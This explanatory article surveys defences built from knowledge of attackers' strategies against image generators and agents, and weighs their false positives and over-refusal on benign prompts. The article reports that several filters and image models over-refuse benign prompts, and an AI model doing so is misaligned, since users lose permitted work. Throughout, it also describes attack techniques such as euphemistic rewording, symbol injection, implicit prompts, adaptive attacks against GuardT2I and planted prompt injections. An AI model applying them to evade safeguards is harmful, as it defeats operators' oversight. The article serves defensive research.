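# Defences that copy the attacker's strategy, and what they cost on benign prompts

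## What a tailored defence is and how its cost to ordinary users is measured

Companies add safeguards to their image generators, chat models and tool-using agents (language models that read web pages, send mail or make payments for a user) so that these systems refuse what company policy forbids. People who want the forbidden output look for wordings that the safeguards miss. A tailored defence is a safeguard built from knowledge of one such attack strategy, often by reusing the attacker's tools or examples. For instance, if attackers rephrase their requests with a language model, a defender can train a filter on thousands of rephrasings written by the same model.

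A defence that copies an attacker's strategy can do well against that attack. Whether it is worth deploying depends just as much on how many permitted requests it blocks or answers poorly and how well it works once an attacker changes tactics, both of which are easy to mismeasure.

### Rewording and implicit prompts

The simplest filters check prompts for words on a list, so attackers avoid those words. Adversarial rewording means rephrasing a forbidden request so that it keeps its aim but a filter no longer detects it. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) sort these changes by size, from altering characters inside a word, to swapping or inserting words, to rewriting the whole sentence. They also distinguish white-box attackers, who have the model's architecture and parameters and can calculate which change will help most,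 from black-box attackers, who have only its outputs and work by trial and error. They found existing defences somewhat effective against prompts that contain an openly forbidden word, but less effective against prompts without one.

An implicit prompt names nothing forbidden yet leads the model to forbidden output. The same technique works with harmless subjects. In *Position*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024) asked an image generator for an iconic iron lattice tower in France, and it drew the Eiffel Tower without being given the name. They collected more than 2,000 such prompts, covering landmarks, food, celebrities, and violent and sexual material, and ran them through six image generators. Some of the violent and sexual prompts passed most of the models' prompt filters and produced images that safety classifiers flagged.

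Yang and colleagues took that last group from a public website where users post their prompts, keeping only those that contained no word from a list of unsafe terms. At least some of the writers may therefore never have thought about a filter. Rewording is deliberate, but an implicit prompt is just a text with a certain effect, and a reader can't tell the writer's purpose from it. Yang and colleagues concede that what counts as implicit varies with culture and that the field has no rigorous definition. A defence against implicit prompts therefore has to judge innocent-looking words, and this is where it starts to interfere with ordinary users' harmless prompts.

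### Three ways of copying an attacker

Defenders can copy an attacker's strategy when they read a prompt, choose training data, or process a prompt before the model receives it.

A defence that recovers the meaning of the input tries to undo the attacker's disguise of a plain request. A language model turns the disguised prompt, or the numerical representation that an image generator computes from it, back into plain words, which the defender then checks. A good translation makes the disguise ineffective, but if the model mistranslates a harmless prompt into something that sounds forbidden, the user is refused an image for a reason they could not have guessed.

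A defender can also prepare in advance by training on attack-like examples. This involves generating many rewordings, labelling them as harmful and training a classifier, or the main model itself, on them. The trained model learns whatever separates these examples from the benign ones in the training data, which may be their harmful aim or a stylistic habit of the language model that wrote them. The proportion of attack examples also matters. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) makes it an adjustable setting of the detector.

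A defender can apply the attacker's technique to all incoming text without judging which prompts are suspicious. If attackers paraphrase, the defender paraphrases every prompt on arrival, hoping to break a carefully tuned string or turn odd wording back into ordinary wording. This causes no false alarms in the strict sense, but it slightly changes every user's request, and paraphrasing a poem or a line of code turns it into a different request.

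### Filtering as a game

The idea of a tailored defence is older than language models. Spammers had learnt to fool e-mail filters by adding innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones, and each time the makers of the filters updated them by hand. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) wanted to compute these updates instead, so they described filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The adversary gains when a spam message arrives but loses something with every change to the message, because an advertisement altered too far no longer sells anything. The classifier gains from correct decisions and loses from errors, with separate penalties for missing a spam message and blocking a legitimate one.

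The filter moves first, as a naive Bayes classifier. It gives each word a score, the logarithm of how much more common the word is in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the scores and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. The adversary knows the scores. It looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings the total under the threshold, and makes them if they cost less than delivery is worth. Then the filter answers that best move. For an incoming message $x'$ it drops the probability that a spammer would write $x'$ and uses the probability that a spammer would end up sending $x'$:

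$$P_A(x' \mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'} P(x \mid \text{spam})$$

Here $A(x)$ is the message the adversary sends in place of $x$, so the sum covers every original message for which the adversary would send $x'$. The probabilities for legitimate mail don't change, because ordinary senders don't disguise their messages.

In one experiment, the adversary could replace up to 20 words per message with synonyms. The test set contained 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones, and the filter's penalty for blocking a legitimate message was ten times its penalty for missing a spam message.

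| Filter and mail | Spam missed (of 481) | Legitimate mail blocked (of 2,412) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, original spam | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary filter, reworded spam | 408 | 2 |
| Attacker-aware filter, reworded spam | 164 | 1 |

The defence recovered most of the loss without increasing false alarms. Dalvi and colleagues' explanation is that a spammer who can easily disguise a message is unlikely to send it undisguised, so a message that looks openly like spam is more likely to be legitimate.

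This is about as good a result as a tailored defence can hope for, and the set-up partly explains it. The filter faced exactly the attacker it was designed for, and that attacker assumed it still faced the old filter. The legitimate mail came from a linguistics mailing list, so it must have looked little like advertising. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides keep playing, in a version where the spammer adds words, the game never settled. Words that looked innocent in one round became suspicious in the next, spammers dropped them, and they looked innocent again.

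In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume that an attacker has perfect knowledge of the classifier. They also gave efficient methods that an attacker without this knowledge can use to work out a simple classifier's rules well enough to attack it.

### Training against the worst case

Dalvi and colleagues computed one reply to one attack. Adversarial training puts the whole exchange inside the training loop: the model trains on attacks generated for the purpose, and so learns to resist them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it a general form:

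$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

In the formula, an example $x$ has the correct label $y$, and $L$ measures how wrong a model with parameters $\theta$ is about it. The inner maximum represents the attack, in which the attacker picks the change $\delta$ from a permitted set $S$ that makes the model most wrong about the example. The outer minimum represents training, which looks for the parameters with the lowest average error over the data $D$ under this attack. In practice, a training program alternates between finding damaging changes to the current examples and updating the model on the altered examples.

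How well the formula works depends on $S$. For images, researchers usually let each pixel change by a small fixed amount, and a gradient method searches that set fairly well. For language, $S$ would have to contain every sentence that keeps the aim of a request, and nobody can write that set down. Defenders instead use a sample, such as paraphrases from a language model, so the maximum is taken only over the examples the generator produced. Mądry and colleagues proposed their formula as a route to guarantees against a broad class of attacks, rather than protection from specific known ones. A tailored defence for text can use the same formula, but it mostly protects against specific known attacks and others close to them.

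### Why robustness can cost accuracy

Even when the training works, it may reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, explain why with a simple case. Suppose a classifier has one strong clue that is right 95% of the time and that an attacker cannot reverse. It also has many weak clues, each barely informative, that together give the right answer more than 99% of the time. An ordinary classifier relies on the weak clues because together they are more accurate. But an attacker can change each of them slightly so that their sum points to the wrong answer. A classifier that ignores the weak clues is safe from this attack, but its accuracy is only 95%. Tsipras and colleagues prove that every classifier in this setting faces a trade-off. One with 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs has at most 19% accuracy under attack,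 and one with 96% has at most 76%. More data would not help, because the trade-off comes from the data distribution itself. In a prompt filter, the weak clues would presumably be features such as vocabulary and tone, which give some information about ordinary users but which anyone can change.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts:

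$$R_{\text{robust}} = R_{\text{natural}} + R_{\text{boundary}}$$

The natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that a permitted change would push across its dividing line. TRADES, the training method Zhang and colleagues propose, adds a penalty with an adjustable weight that pushes the dividing line away from the examples. On CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs, increasing the weight raised accuracy under attack from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 91.3% to 81.7%. On handwritten digits, the same adjustment raised accuracy under attack from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by only a quarter of a percentage point. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is probably because digits are easier to classify.

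Researchers still disagree about whether adversarial training must reduce ordinary accuracy. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) cites Preetum Nakkiran's proposal that the loss comes from using too simple a class of models. This fits the finding of Mądry and colleagues that robust networks need considerably more capacity than ordinary ones. Tsipras and colleagues themselves found that adversarial training can improve ordinary accuracy when training examples are few, because the attacks then serve as extra data. However, *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle. Nearly all this evidence concerns classifiers that face small numerical changes to their inputs. It gives some reason to expect that defences against reworded prompts will reduce performance on benign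 ones, but it does not show by how much.

### Measuring the attack

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. It depends on how success is judged, so two papers that use different judges can report different rates for the same attack on the same model. For violent and sexual images, Yang and colleagues counted a success when either of two safety classifiers flagged an image. Requiring both to flag it could have lowered their rates but not raised them.

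The choice of attacker matters more. A static attack is fixed in advance, without regard to the defence being tested. An adaptive attacker designs or revises the attack against that particular defence, for example by trying a wording, seeing whether it gets through, and trying another. Liu and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the text an agent reads while working on a user's task. The static attack succeeded in 59.6% of cases without any defence and in 0.0% with a filter called PIGuard. When an automatic search revised the planted text against the defended agent, the success rate rose to 26.7%.

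An adaptive test may search poorly for attacks. Against the undefended agent, the adaptive attack succeeded 52.5% of the time, slightly less often than the fixed one. Its success rate is therefore a lower bound on what a better attacker could achieve.

### Measuring the cost

The usual measure of how much a filter or guard model hinders ordinary users is its false positive rate, the share of benign prompts that it wrongly flags or blocks. A guard model is a separate model that classifies prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. A benign prompt is any request that the policy allows, whatever words it contains. Over-refusal is the refusal of benign prompts by the whole system, whether the refusal comes from a filter or from the chat model's own training. Both measures depend on what the policy allows, which the people labelling the test set decide in borderline cases.

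Agents need a broader measure than refusals, because a defence can ruin a task without refusing anything, for example by deleting a sentence that contains a needed account number. Clean utility is the share of ordinary tasks that a defended system completes when no attack is present. It means little without the same figure for the undefended system, which is seldom close to 100%. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, an agent running on the small model GPT-4o-mini completed 65.8% of its tasks with no defence and 44.5% with the PIGuard filter, so the filter reduced the number of completed tasks by about a third.

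Image models raise a further difficulty. Concept erasure, which changes an image model so that it no longer produces a chosen kind of content, refuses nobody. It may simply draw everything else a little worse. Researchers track this with two scores. The first is FID (Fréchet inception distance), a distance between the statistics of generated and real images. An image-recognition network turns every picture into a list of numbers, the evaluator computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of those lists for the real pictures ($r$) and for the generated ones ($g$), and the score is

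$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

A lower FID is better, and identical statistics give zero. With few images, the estimates of mean and covariance are noisy and the distance tends to be too large, so a model will look worse on 1,000 images than on 30,000. FID values from different papers therefore cannot be compared. The informative figure is the difference in FID between the defended and undefended models when one team scores both in the same way.

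The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt, and higher is better. CLIP is a model trained on captioned images to place text and images in the same numerical space, and the score reflects how close an image is to its prompt in that space. It can show when a model draws good-looking images of the wrong thing, which FID may miss. Both scores are averages over large sets of everyday prompts, so a model that had lost only the ability to draw ketchup would score almost exactly as before.

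### What a small percentage does to a large number of prompts

Suppose an image service receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful and 999,000 are benign. A filter with a 1% false positive rate would block 9,990 of the benign prompts. The table compares two hypothetical filters on this traffic.

| | Catches 95%, 1% false positives | Catches 99%, 2% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts caught | 950 | 990 |
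| Benign prompts blocked | 9,990 | 19,980 |
| Share of blocked prompts that are harmful | 8.7% | 4.7% |

With the looser filter, more than nine out of ten blocked prompts are benign. The stricter filter blocks 40 more harmful prompts and 9,990 more benign ones, or about 250 benign prompts for each additional harmful one. Researchers would usually report this as a drop in missed attacks from 5% to 1%, with a rise of one percentage point in the false positive rate.

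Whether a ratio of 250 to 1 is acceptable depends on the harm. It may well be acceptable for the gravest material, but it is hard to defend for mildly gory pictures. Dalvi and colleagues weighted errors in the opposite direction, treating a blocked legitimate message as 10, 100 or 1,000 times as bad as a missed spam message in their experiments, because they regarded false positives as the main drawback of a spam filter. An operator who chooses a threshold implicitly decides how to weigh the two kinds of error.

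The proportion of a filter's alarms that are correct depends as much on the share of harmful prompts as on the filter. If 1 in 100 prompts were harmful, the looser filter would catch 9,500 of them and block 9,900 benign prompts, so about half its alarms would be correct. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, about 99% would be correct. A balanced test set therefore gives an operator almost no idea how likely an alarm is to be correct on live traffic.

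Very low false positive rates are also hard to measure. For half of the looser filter's alarms to be correct when 1 prompt in 1,000 is harmful, its false positive rate would have to fall just below 0.1%. That is about one false alarm on a test set of 1,000 benign prompts, and a difference between one and three false alarms could easily be chance. The spam filters in the synonym experiment blocked one or two legitimate messages out of 2,412, so the drop from two to one is not by itself evidence of improvement.

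### Hard negatives

A benign test set can be too easy as well as too small, because most everyday prompts look nothing like an attack. A request for a sunset over a harbour will pass almost any filter, so a test set full of such requests will give almost any filter a good score. False positives occur mostly among hard negatives, which are benign prompts that resemble forbidden ones in wording, subject or appearance, such as a nurse's question about a fatal dose or a request for an anatomical drawing. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use ketchup as their example in *AEGIS*. A defence that suppresses whatever looks like blood will also damage pictures of ketchup.

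A test set of easy prompts can greatly underestimate how many benign prompts a filter blocks. In an invented example, 98% of the benign prompts are easy and 2% are hard, and a filter flags 0.1% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. Testing on easy prompts alone gives a false positive rate of 0.1%, which predicts about 1,000 wrongly blocked prompts among the 999,000. The filter would actually block about 7,000, and about 6,000 of those would come from the small group of users whose legitimate work or interests lie near the forbidden subject. A nurse or a horror illustrator might find the service close to useless even though the filter's published error rate was 0.1%.

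Tailored defences are especially prone to this problem. An attack that avoids forbidden words succeeds because it resembles innocent text, so a defence that learns from such attacks is learning from examples that closely resemble the hard negatives. Huang and colleagues describe this difficulty in image generators, where existing defences either let through prompts that name nothing forbidden or spoil harmless pictures that look similar. The low false positive count of Dalvi and colleagues does not show that tailored defences avoid the problem, because messages about linguistics are easy negatives for a spam filter. Mail from a shop that the recipient uses would have been a harder test.

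A test set made up only of hard negatives misleads in the opposite direction. It would give a block rate of 30% for the imaginary filter above, which blocks 0.7% of all benign prompts. Converting one figure to the other requires knowing how common the hard cases are in real traffic, and usually only the company that runs the service can count them.

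## GuardT2I: a language model that recovers the hidden meaning of image prompts

An image generator's text encoder turns the user's prompt into a set of numbers, called the embedding, and the rest of the system generates the image from the embedding. In Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, the encoder comes from CLIP, the model behind the CLIP score, so texts that match similar pictures get similar numbers. Two prompts that look nothing alike to a reader can therefore produce much the same image.

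Attackers rely on this, and defenders can too. *GuardT2I* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) proposed checking the embedding instead of the prompt. A language model translates the embedding back into plain words, and two simple tests on those words determine whether the image is generated.

### Why filters that read the prompt miss rewordings

Text classifiers should do better than word lists because they learn from labelled examples what harmful text looks like, but they still classify a prompt by its wording, not by what the image generator will produce from it. *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to exploit this gap. Vocabulary substitution replaces explicit terms with euphemisms or indirect descriptions while keeping the sentence fluent. Symbol injection adds strings that look like nonsense but shift the prompt's embedding towards forbidden content.

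Qi and colleagues tested four text filters on both kinds of sexual prompts and on harmless image captions. The table shows the results.

| Filter | Missed, substituted words | Missed, injected symbols | Harmless captions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 96.9% | 30.3% | 1.0% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 83.0% | 15.5% | 2.0% |
| AWS Comprehend | 86.0% | 13.0% | 4.0% |
| NSFW Text Classifier (open source) | 37.9% | 3.4% | 29.4% |

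The commercial filters rarely blocked ordinary users' prompts, but they missed most of the fluent rewordings. The open-source classifier missed fewer but blocked nearly three in ten harmless captions. All four caught injected nonsense more often, presumably because it looks odd or still contains pieces of explicit words.

### From the embedding back to words

GuardT2I copies the embedding while the image generator starts drawing. Its language model has 24 layers, each with an added component that lets the embedding influence the choice of the next word. The model writes a sentence, which Yang and colleagues call the prompt interpretation.

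A program then compares the interpretation with a list of 25 forbidden words, mostly sexual ones. A second, ready-made model scores how similar the interpretation is to the prompt the user typed. If $p$ is the prompt and $\hat{p}$ its interpretation, GuardT2I stops the image when

$$V(\hat{p}) = 1 \quad \text{or} \quad \text{sim}(p, \hat{p}) < s$$

where $V$ is 1 if the interpretation contains a listed word and $s$ is a threshold that the operator chooses. A harmless prompt should come back almost unchanged. One caption about bread and pastries on a plate came back with a single extra word and a similarity of 0.99. A disguised prompt should come back as what it really asks for, which reads quite differently. Seven attack prompts that Yang and colleagues print as examples scored between 0.01 and 0.37.

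To train the language model, they drew 10 million captions at random from LAION-COCO, a collection of 600 million captions for images on the web. They ran each caption through the text encoder and taught the model to reproduce the caption from its embedding $e$, by minimising

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_0, \dots, y_{t-1};\, e)$$

Here $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the words (or pieces of words) of the caption, $y_0$ marks the start, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to each word that actually comes next. Yang and colleagues left sexual and violent captions in the data because a model that had not been trained on such words could not write them in an interpretation. They used no attack prompts. Like attackers, GuardT2I uses knowledge of the encoder, so it does not depend on a collection of known attacks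 that will go out of date.

GuardT2I detects attacks mainly through its similarity test, which flags prompts that differ too much from their interpretations, whether or not those interpretations contain forbidden words. Yang and colleagues measured the word list and the similarity test, separately and together, by AUROC, the probability that a random attack prompt looks more suspicious than a random benign one. Guessing gives 50%. Averaged over four attack sets, the word list reached 59.7%, the similarity test 94.6%, and the two together 95.6%.

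A benign prompt that the language model cannot reproduce will then also look like an attack. One false alarm, which scored 0.69, was for an image containing words such as "malayalam". Yang and colleagues consider such mistakes less harmful because the image generator has trouble drawing rare terms anyway. That does little to help the affected users, and Malayalam has more than 30 million speakers.

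The scores of the missed prompts are more worrying. A request for a fake news picture of Donald Trump in jail scored 0.74, and one involving the film villain Thanos scored 0.92. A harmless caption about the view from a porch scored 0.90, so any similarity threshold high enough to block the Thanos prompt would also have blocked the porch caption. Yang and colleagues suggest adding names such as Trump's to the word list, but this would also block every permitted picture of him.

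### Detection and false alarms in the original tests

The target was Stable Diffusion 1.5. Yang and colleagues used I2P, a set of about 4,700 human-written prompts from online communities, and a subset of 200 sexual prompts from it. Four other sets, SneakyPrompt, MMA-Diffusion, Ring-A-Bell and P4D, came from attack programs. They compared GuardT2I with the three commercial services in the table above and two open-source classifiers, NSFW Text Classifier and Detoxify. They set each filter to catch 95% of the attacks and counted the benign prompts it flagged.

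| Attack set | GuardT2I | OpenAI Moderation | AWS Comprehend |
|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 6.5% | 4.4% | 19.8% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 6.6% | 40.2% | 5.0% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 0.4% | 0.7% | 6.3% |
| P4D | 41.7% | 25.4% | 80.4% |
| I2P, sexual prompts | 25.5% | 35.5% | 90.5% |
| I2P, all prompts | 35.0% | 59.1% | 95.6% |
| Average | 19.3% | 27.6% | 49.6% |

The other three filters averaged between 54% and 79%. GuardT2I had the best average and the most consistent results, though OpenAI's service did better on two of the sets. Yang and colleagues write that GuardT2I's false positive rate is 89% below the best competitor's average, but it is 30% below according to the averages in their table.

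A false positive rate of 19.3% is also far too high for most services. In the earlier example of a million prompts, 1,000 of them harmful, GuardT2I would block 950 harmful prompts and about 192,000 benign ones. An operator would have to choose a less strict threshold. When Yang and colleagues held the false positive rate at 5%, attacks succeeded 11.7% of the time on average. On the same sexual prompts, attacks succeeded 62% to 72% of the time against ESD and SLD, two methods that suppress forbidden content inside the image generator.

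GuardT2I's translation and similarity test took 0.06 seconds, while Stable Diffusion took almost 18 seconds to generate an image on the same hardware. The check runs alongside image generation, so it doesn't delay users whose prompts pass, and the system can stop generating almost at once if a prompt is flagged.

### An attacker who knows the filter

Yang and colleagues also tested an attacker with complete knowledge of both the image generator and GuardT2I. They modified MMA-Diffusion, which adjusts a prompt until its embedding leads to forbidden content, by adding a high similarity score from GuardT2I as a second goal. A weight set the balance between the two goals, and they ran the modified attack on 100 prompts at each weight.

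| Weight on fooling GuardT2I | Prompts that passed | Of those, unsafe images | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 33% | 36% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 26% | 16% |
| 0.8 | 71% | 13% | 9% |

Evading the filter conflicts with producing forbidden images. To pass the similarity test, a prompt has to read like its own interpretation, which makes its meaning harder to hide. Few prompts got through when the attack gave low weight to evading the filter, and most got through when it gave high weight, but these had lost the forbidden content. The images from successful attacks also tended to be of poorer quality.

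This is a strength of the design, but the figures are a lower bound on the attacks' success rate. When Yang and colleagues doubled the number of search steps, to about 30 minutes of computing per prompt, the highest success rate rose from 16% to 24%, and it might have risen further with more steps. They counted an image as unsafe only if Stable Diffusion's built-in safety checker flagged it. That checker let through 53% of MMA-Diffusion prompts in tests by Qi and colleagues, so it may have missed some successful attacks on GuardT2I.

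At the 5% false positive rate, 26.4% of the sexual prompts in I2P succeeded against GuardT2I, a slightly higher rate than the adaptive attack achieved. People wrote these prompts before GuardT2I existed. The adaptive attack produced oddly worded strings, which GuardT2I is well suited to catch because it checks whether text survives translation. An adaptive attack that searched for fluent sentences would be a more informative test.

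### Where the cost falls, and what other teams found

GuardT2I doesn't change the image generator, so a prompt that passes the filter produces exactly the same image as it would without the filter. Average quality scores for accepted prompts therefore can't be used to measure the filter's harm to benign users. Yang and colleagues report an FID of 52.1 for GuardT2I and 49.2 for ESD, which does alter the generator, but they give no score for the undefended model. The filter harms only the users whose harmless prompts it blocks, because they get no image.

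Qi and colleagues found that GuardT2I let through only 27.2% of harmless captions from Conceptual Captions, a large set of web image captions, and 52.3% of those from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. They included refused prompts when they scored image quality, and the CLIP score on Conceptual Captions fell from 27.5 without a defence to 21.6 with GuardT2I. GuardT2I still missed about a quarter of the sexual prompts with substituted words.

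In *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead set every detector to flag 5% of their benign prompts. Yang and colleagues had used the same rate and the same image generator, so the two papers' results can be roughly compared.

| Attack set | Attacks stopped, Yang and colleagues | Prompts detected, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell, sexual | 96.8% | 83.7% |
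| P4D | 91.3% | 46.9% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 89.8% | 55.4% |
| I2P, sexual | 73.6% | 50.1% |

The fall from 91% to 47% is hard to explain entirely by differences in method. Part of it may come from how the results were counted, since an attack can also fail because the image turns out harmless, and the selection of prompts may differ too. On violent prompts, which the first team did not test at this setting, Li and colleagues found that GuardT2I detected 25.1% of those from Ring-A-Bell and 17.7% of those from I2P.

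GuardT2I's training data could explain both teams' results. The similarity test works only if the language model can reproduce benign prompts, and the model learnt to do so on captions from a single collection. It would reproduce captions in another style less exactly, so they would look more like attacks. A strict threshold would then cause many false alarms, while one loose enough to hold them at 5% would miss many attacks. This is a conjecture, and both teams were promoting their own detectors, so they had little reason to tune GuardT2I carefully. Still, the original figures do not seem to carry over to benign prompts from other sources.

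Translating the embedding may also be unnecessary. SafeGuider, proposed by Qi and colleagues, passes only the embedding of the end-of-prompt marker to a small classifier trained on benign captions and two collections of attacks. In their own tests, it flagged 0.7% of harmless prompts from Conceptual Captions and 0.15% from COCO, and missed at most 5.5% of the prompts in any attack set, including sets not used in training. *InGuard* (2026) also classifies prompts from the generator's own embeddings. Unlike these systems, GuardT2I needs no attack examples and produces a readable interpretation that a moderator can check when a user complains.

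### Harmless words and forbidden pictures

Translation can recover only what the embedding already contains. For the earlier prompt that led to the Eiffel Tower without naming it, the language model may write the name if the encoder has placed the description close to it, and a word list can then catch it. If the model returns the description unchanged, the prompt passes both tests, because the interpretation contains no listed word and matches the original perfectly. GuardT2I therefore cannot distinguish a fluent implicit prompt from a benign one when the translation is faithful.

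Some content appears only in the image. A prompt can describe a red liquid without any word for blood, and the encoder may correctly represent it as a red liquid, though it may look like blood in the picture. AEGIS is a defence built from prompts that rely on this kind of visual resemblance. Other cases come from how image generators behave. Zhao, Chen and colleagues, in *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (2026), point out that the word "zombie" is innocent in a text but often leads to gory pictures. They also note that image generators handle prohibition badly, so a prompt for an image showing that something indecent is forbidden may produce a picture of the indecent thing.

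The low detection rates for violence fit this account, although GuardT2I's mainly sexual word list may have contributed. Li and colleagues' own detector, CSTI, provides some further evidence because it checks for harmful content after image generation has begun. At each generation step, Stable Diffusion computes one response with the prompt and one without it, and uses the difference to steer the image. CSTI examines this difference at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50, then makes a single decision. On the violent I2P prompts, CSTI detected 84.7%, compared with GuardT2I's 17.7%. The comparison comes from CSTI's inventors and includes no attacker who adapts to CSTI, but it suggests that harmful content is much easier to detect once generation has begun. Waiting takes computing time, though stopping at step 15 still saves over 60% of the time needed for a full image.

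### Rewriting the prompt and checking the image

Zhao and colleagues' system, VALOR, rewrites suspicious prompts instead of refusing them, so a wrongly flagged user still gets an image. It checks for listed words and measures how close the prompt is to a set of unsafe phrases. It also looks for combinations that are offensive only together, such as a pole dance in a parliament, and analyses the grammar for prohibitions attached to something unsafe. If any check flags the prompt, a language model rewrites it using instructions for that kind of problem. The generator then makes an image, which a classifier checks. If the image still looks unsafe, VALOR adds a request for a safe illustration style to the prompt and generates another.

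VALOR raised the share of safe images on I2P's sexual prompts to 92.7%, from 67.9% with plain Stable Diffusion 1.4. On COCO captions, the CLIP score stayed at 24.65 and the FID improved from 17.04 to 15.89. A defence that leaves benign prompts alone has no obvious way to improve their images, so the change in FID probably reflects measurement noise or unneeded rewriting. The language model added 0.6 to 2.5 seconds per prompt, and the slowest model more than doubled the 1.8 seconds that Stable Diffusion 1.4 takes.

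Zhao and colleagues also tried rewriting every prompt without checking it first. This produced 97.3% safe images, against 96.8% for the full system, so the checks barely reduced safety and spared benign prompts unnecessary changes. It is less clear how many they spared, because one table lists the full system's false positive rate as 6.5% and another as 0.0% for the same task, language model and image generator. The test set contained only about 150 benign prompts, so 6.5% is ten of them.

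A false alarm does less harm in VALOR than in GuardT2I because the user still gets a picture. But the picture may show something the user didn't ask for, and the user cannot know that a language model changed the request unless the service says so. The tests used only fixed sets of attacks, so they don't show how well VALOR would do against someone who revises a prompt after seeing each result.

### Hiding the filter's decision

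*Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) addresses that kind of attacker. When a service blocks prompts, each attempt returns either a picture or a refusal, and a search program can use these results to work out which prompts the filter blocks. Disciplined Diffusion always returns a picture and alters only the region it identifies as unsafe.

A small network first adjusts the prompt's embedding so that harmful and benign prompts lie further apart. The system then finds the 11 nearest stored examples of each kind, and a second network computes a safety score from the distances. If the prompt scores as safe, the user receives the image unaltered. Otherwise, the generator draws a provisional image that the user doesn't see. The system adds noise to one patch of it at a time and measures how much this lowers the image's similarity to the harmful examples. A sharp drop means the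 patch was contributing unsafe content, so the system blurs it.

The CLIP score for COCO captions was 24.45 with the defence and 24.56 without it. On four sets of sexual prompts, a detector found 96.7% to 99.7% fewer exposed body parts with the defence. But at the setting that Zhang and colleagues chose, Stable Diffusion's safety checker still classed the result as harmful for 14% to 20% of the attack prompts. They also report inconsistent reductions in body parts for one of the sets, 99.5% in the main results and 92.8% in the analysis of the system's components.

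Whether the design withholds a signal from attackers depends on how the altered images look. Zhang and colleagues specify a blur as the last step, yet they describe their sample outputs as free of blurring, with clothed figures where the undefended model produced nudity. An attacker would learn nearly as much from a visible blur as from a refusal. Even if the change is seamless, the attacker can still check the picture for the forbidden content, by eye or with a classifier. Zhang and colleagues used prepared prompts and did not let an attacker probe the running system, so the main advantage they claim remains untested.

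The paper also does not report how often the safety score flags harmless prompts. The small change in the CLIP score suggests that this is rare for everyday captions, or that the blurring does little harm to the match between text and image. When every prompt went through the blurring stage, the benign CLIP score fell to 23.60 according to the paper's table, or 24.4 according to its main text. These scores are averages, and a user whose prompt is wrongly flagged could still get a portrait with a blurred patch in the middle.

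### Over-refusal in image generators

The everyday captions in most of these tests are easy negatives. *OVERT* (2025), by Cheng, Huang and colleagues, was the first large benchmark to test image generators for over-refusal. An automatic process produces its hard negatives, and a companion set contains harmful prompts. The evaluators counted how many benign prompts each generator refused and how many harmful prompts it handled safely. They found over-refusal in several leading models and many content categories. The models that handled harmful prompts more safely also tended to refuse more benign ones.

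Li and colleagues ran their collection of detectors on 1,600 of OVERT's benign prompts with two versions of Stable Diffusion. The table gives the false positive rates.

| Detector | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|
| NSFW Text Classifier | 38.4% | 38.4% |
| GuardT2I | 32.5% | 26.1% |
| Latent Guard | 16.4% | 14.2% |
| CSTI | 5.3% | 8.3% |

Latent Guard, like SafeGuider, looks for harmful concepts in the prompt's embedding without translating it into text. CSTI had an advantage here because Li and colleagues first adapted it, and the other detectors they could train, on 200 other OVERT prompts, but ran the rest as released. GuardT2I would reject between a quarter and a third of hard negatives like these.

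## AdvUnlearn: removing a concept from an image model while attacking it

A filter such as GuardT2I leaves the image generator able to draw what the policy forbids, and anyone who runs a published model can delete the filter. Concept erasure changes the model itself, but attackers can often bring an erased concept back by rewording the prompt. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024) introduces AdvUnlearn, which copies those attackers by attacking the model throughout the erasure and training it to resist each attack. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also measured image quality with and without a training term that protects benign prompts, which directly tests whether copying an attacker harms ordinary images.

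### How plain erasure works

Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step. A network called the U-Net takes the noisy image $x_t$ and the prompt's embedding and predicts the noise to remove. The prompt's contribution to the image is the U-Net's prediction with the prompt minus its prediction without one. CSTI examines this difference.

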